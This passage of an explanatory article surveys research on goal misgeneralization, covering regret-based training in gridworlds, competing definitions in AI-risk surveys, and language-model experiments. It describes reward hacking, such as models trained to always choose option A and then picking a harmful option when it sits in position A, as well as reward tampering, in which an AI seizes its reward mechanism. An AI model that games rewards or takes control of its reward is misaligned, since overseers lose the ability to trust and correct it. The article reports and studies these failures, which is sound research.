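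The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most room to improve. The regret of policy π on level θ is the best possible return minus the return it actually gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary picks levels that make the regret large, and the agent learns to make it small. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep picking mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The adversary seeks high regret instead of low scores because it could get low scores just by choosing mazes in which no agent can reach the cheese.

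The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible also gets a return within ε of the best possible after deployment, for any mix of levels in the same space. In the basic version, the agent can see the whole level, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has at most ε regret on any level.

The team tested this in three gridworlds. For ordinary training, they drew levels at random and fixed the share of distinguishing levels for each run, trying values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, as well as 0 and 100%. They then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

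| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Agents can therefore keep a proxy even when several percent of their training levels contradict it. This is much stronger evidence than the CoinRun sweep, in which most of the failures disappeared once such levels made up 2% of training.

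Regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels. In the corner game, every version generalized correctly when 1% of levels were of this kind. The best version could make small edits to high-regret levels and had the exact maximum return for each. It generalized correctly in all three games at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

Researchers can compute that maximum in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. A more practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. In keys and chests, this made the editing method perform worse than ordinary training, probably because agents rarely do well by chance on levels with few chests, so their highest return didn't show how much better they could have done. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the edits could create some.

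The theory also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels that matter, but a developer who never thought of moving the coin may not have checked the reward for that case. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could choose, so it doesn't help with a change the training software can't produce.

### Looser and stricter uses

Surveys of AI risks tend to define the term loosely. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) pair goal misgeneralization with goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. They call a goal misgeneralized when it seems right in training but proves wrong in deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses nearly the same pair and describes an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces undesired outputs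 in new situations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data".

None of these definitions specifies that the system remains competent. The last one could cover a system that breaks down in new conditions, a case Langosco and colleagues wanted to exclude. Bengio and colleagues and the international report both illustrate the term with the CoinRun agent, which kept its skills, so readers may still learn the right meaning from the example.

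The definitions also conflict over the word "underspecified". Google DeepMind says underspecification causes goal misgeneralization, because several goals fit the same training data. Bengio and colleagues associate underspecification with misspecification and attribute misgeneralization to limited training data.

They also extend the term to reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. Their analogy is a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and, once grown, takes the fish from its trainer's hands. They argue that this is the correct way for the AI to generalize, since it earns the most reward. That fits poorly with the word "misgeneralization", as the forum critics might have pointed out. It also fits poorly with the ICML author's reply, because an AI that controls its reward would score very well on the reward it receives and badly only by the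 standard its designers intended.

Papers closer to the experiments usually define the term more strictly. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, defines goal misgeneralization as keeping capabilities while pursuing the wrong objective. Brown and Young also require the agent to remain competent, but they treat the failure as part of a wider problem, "goal generalisation", which is how to predict an agent's behavior in new situations from its training history. Their method describes an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. This could in principle predict success as well as failure, which is harder with a concept that covers only failures.

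Philosophers have also started to use the term. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that misaligned AI would disempower humanity, and treats goal misgeneralization as one possible source of misalignment. It describes the agent in keys and chests as having acquired the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests, which fits the agent's behavior better than saying that one goal replaced the other. Some misalignment in artificial agents would be unsurprising if the word is defined weakly, but an argument for disempowerment needs a much stronger kind, and picking up too many keys doesn't show that an agent would sacrifice nearly everything else for them.

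### Language models that choose A

Some researchers have applied the competence requirement to language models and measured it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The setup resembles CoinRun because every reward was correct, but the models could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 problems with the answers shuffled.

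Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right. The same model trained on shuffled answers chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, were less affected.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the models could still do the math by looking for cases where a model's written reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose the wrong option. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model that got only about 26% of problems right after the biased training, did this on 29% of problems according to an automatic check and 43% when another language model judged the answers. So roughly two fifths to three fifths of its wrong answers came with correct reasoning. The other wrong answers may reflect lost skill. For Qwen2.5 3B, the two checks gave very different results, 19% and 66%.

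The habit also spread to other subjects. In one test, the researchers offered Qwen2.5 1.5B a harmful option and an honest one. It picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but the swap shows that the model was responding to the option's position, not its harm.

Mishra and colleagues call their setup a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization. There is good evidence that some of the models were competent, but it is less clear that they had a goal. "Choose A" is a very simple rule, so a model that follows it would probably count as a device under Definition 2.1, and choosing A hardly seems to be the "non-trivial task" that the DeepMind team wanted. CoinRun is a better example in this respect, because reaching the end of a level takes skill.

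Other work on language models draws the same distinction without using the term. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) separates failures of capability from capable behavior that developers didn't intend, and cites the ICML paper for the latter. The researchers taught a small model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but cut accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. The two sets contained the same questions, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. Because the researchers had built in both characters, the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible.

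*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents based on language models, defines goal misgeneralization as meeting the intended objectives in training but pursuing different ones in deployment. This definition includes no condition about the agent's skill. It warns that a slight difference in objective can affect many later actions in a long task before anyone notices.

### What is left of the old vocabulary

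Researchers seem to have stopped using "objective robustness" in new work, although the term still appears on ICML's page for Langosco and Sharkey's 2021 poster. "Capability robustness" has lasted longer, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it in 2025 when warning that making an agent's skills more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could make matters worse.

Some researchers have also replaced the ICML paper's mismatched pair of terms with a parallel one. The DeepMind paper already uses "capability misgeneralization". *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues with distinguishing "capability mis-generalization" from "goal mis-generalization". The first concerns how well an agent carries out its targets, and the second concerns whether those targets are valid.
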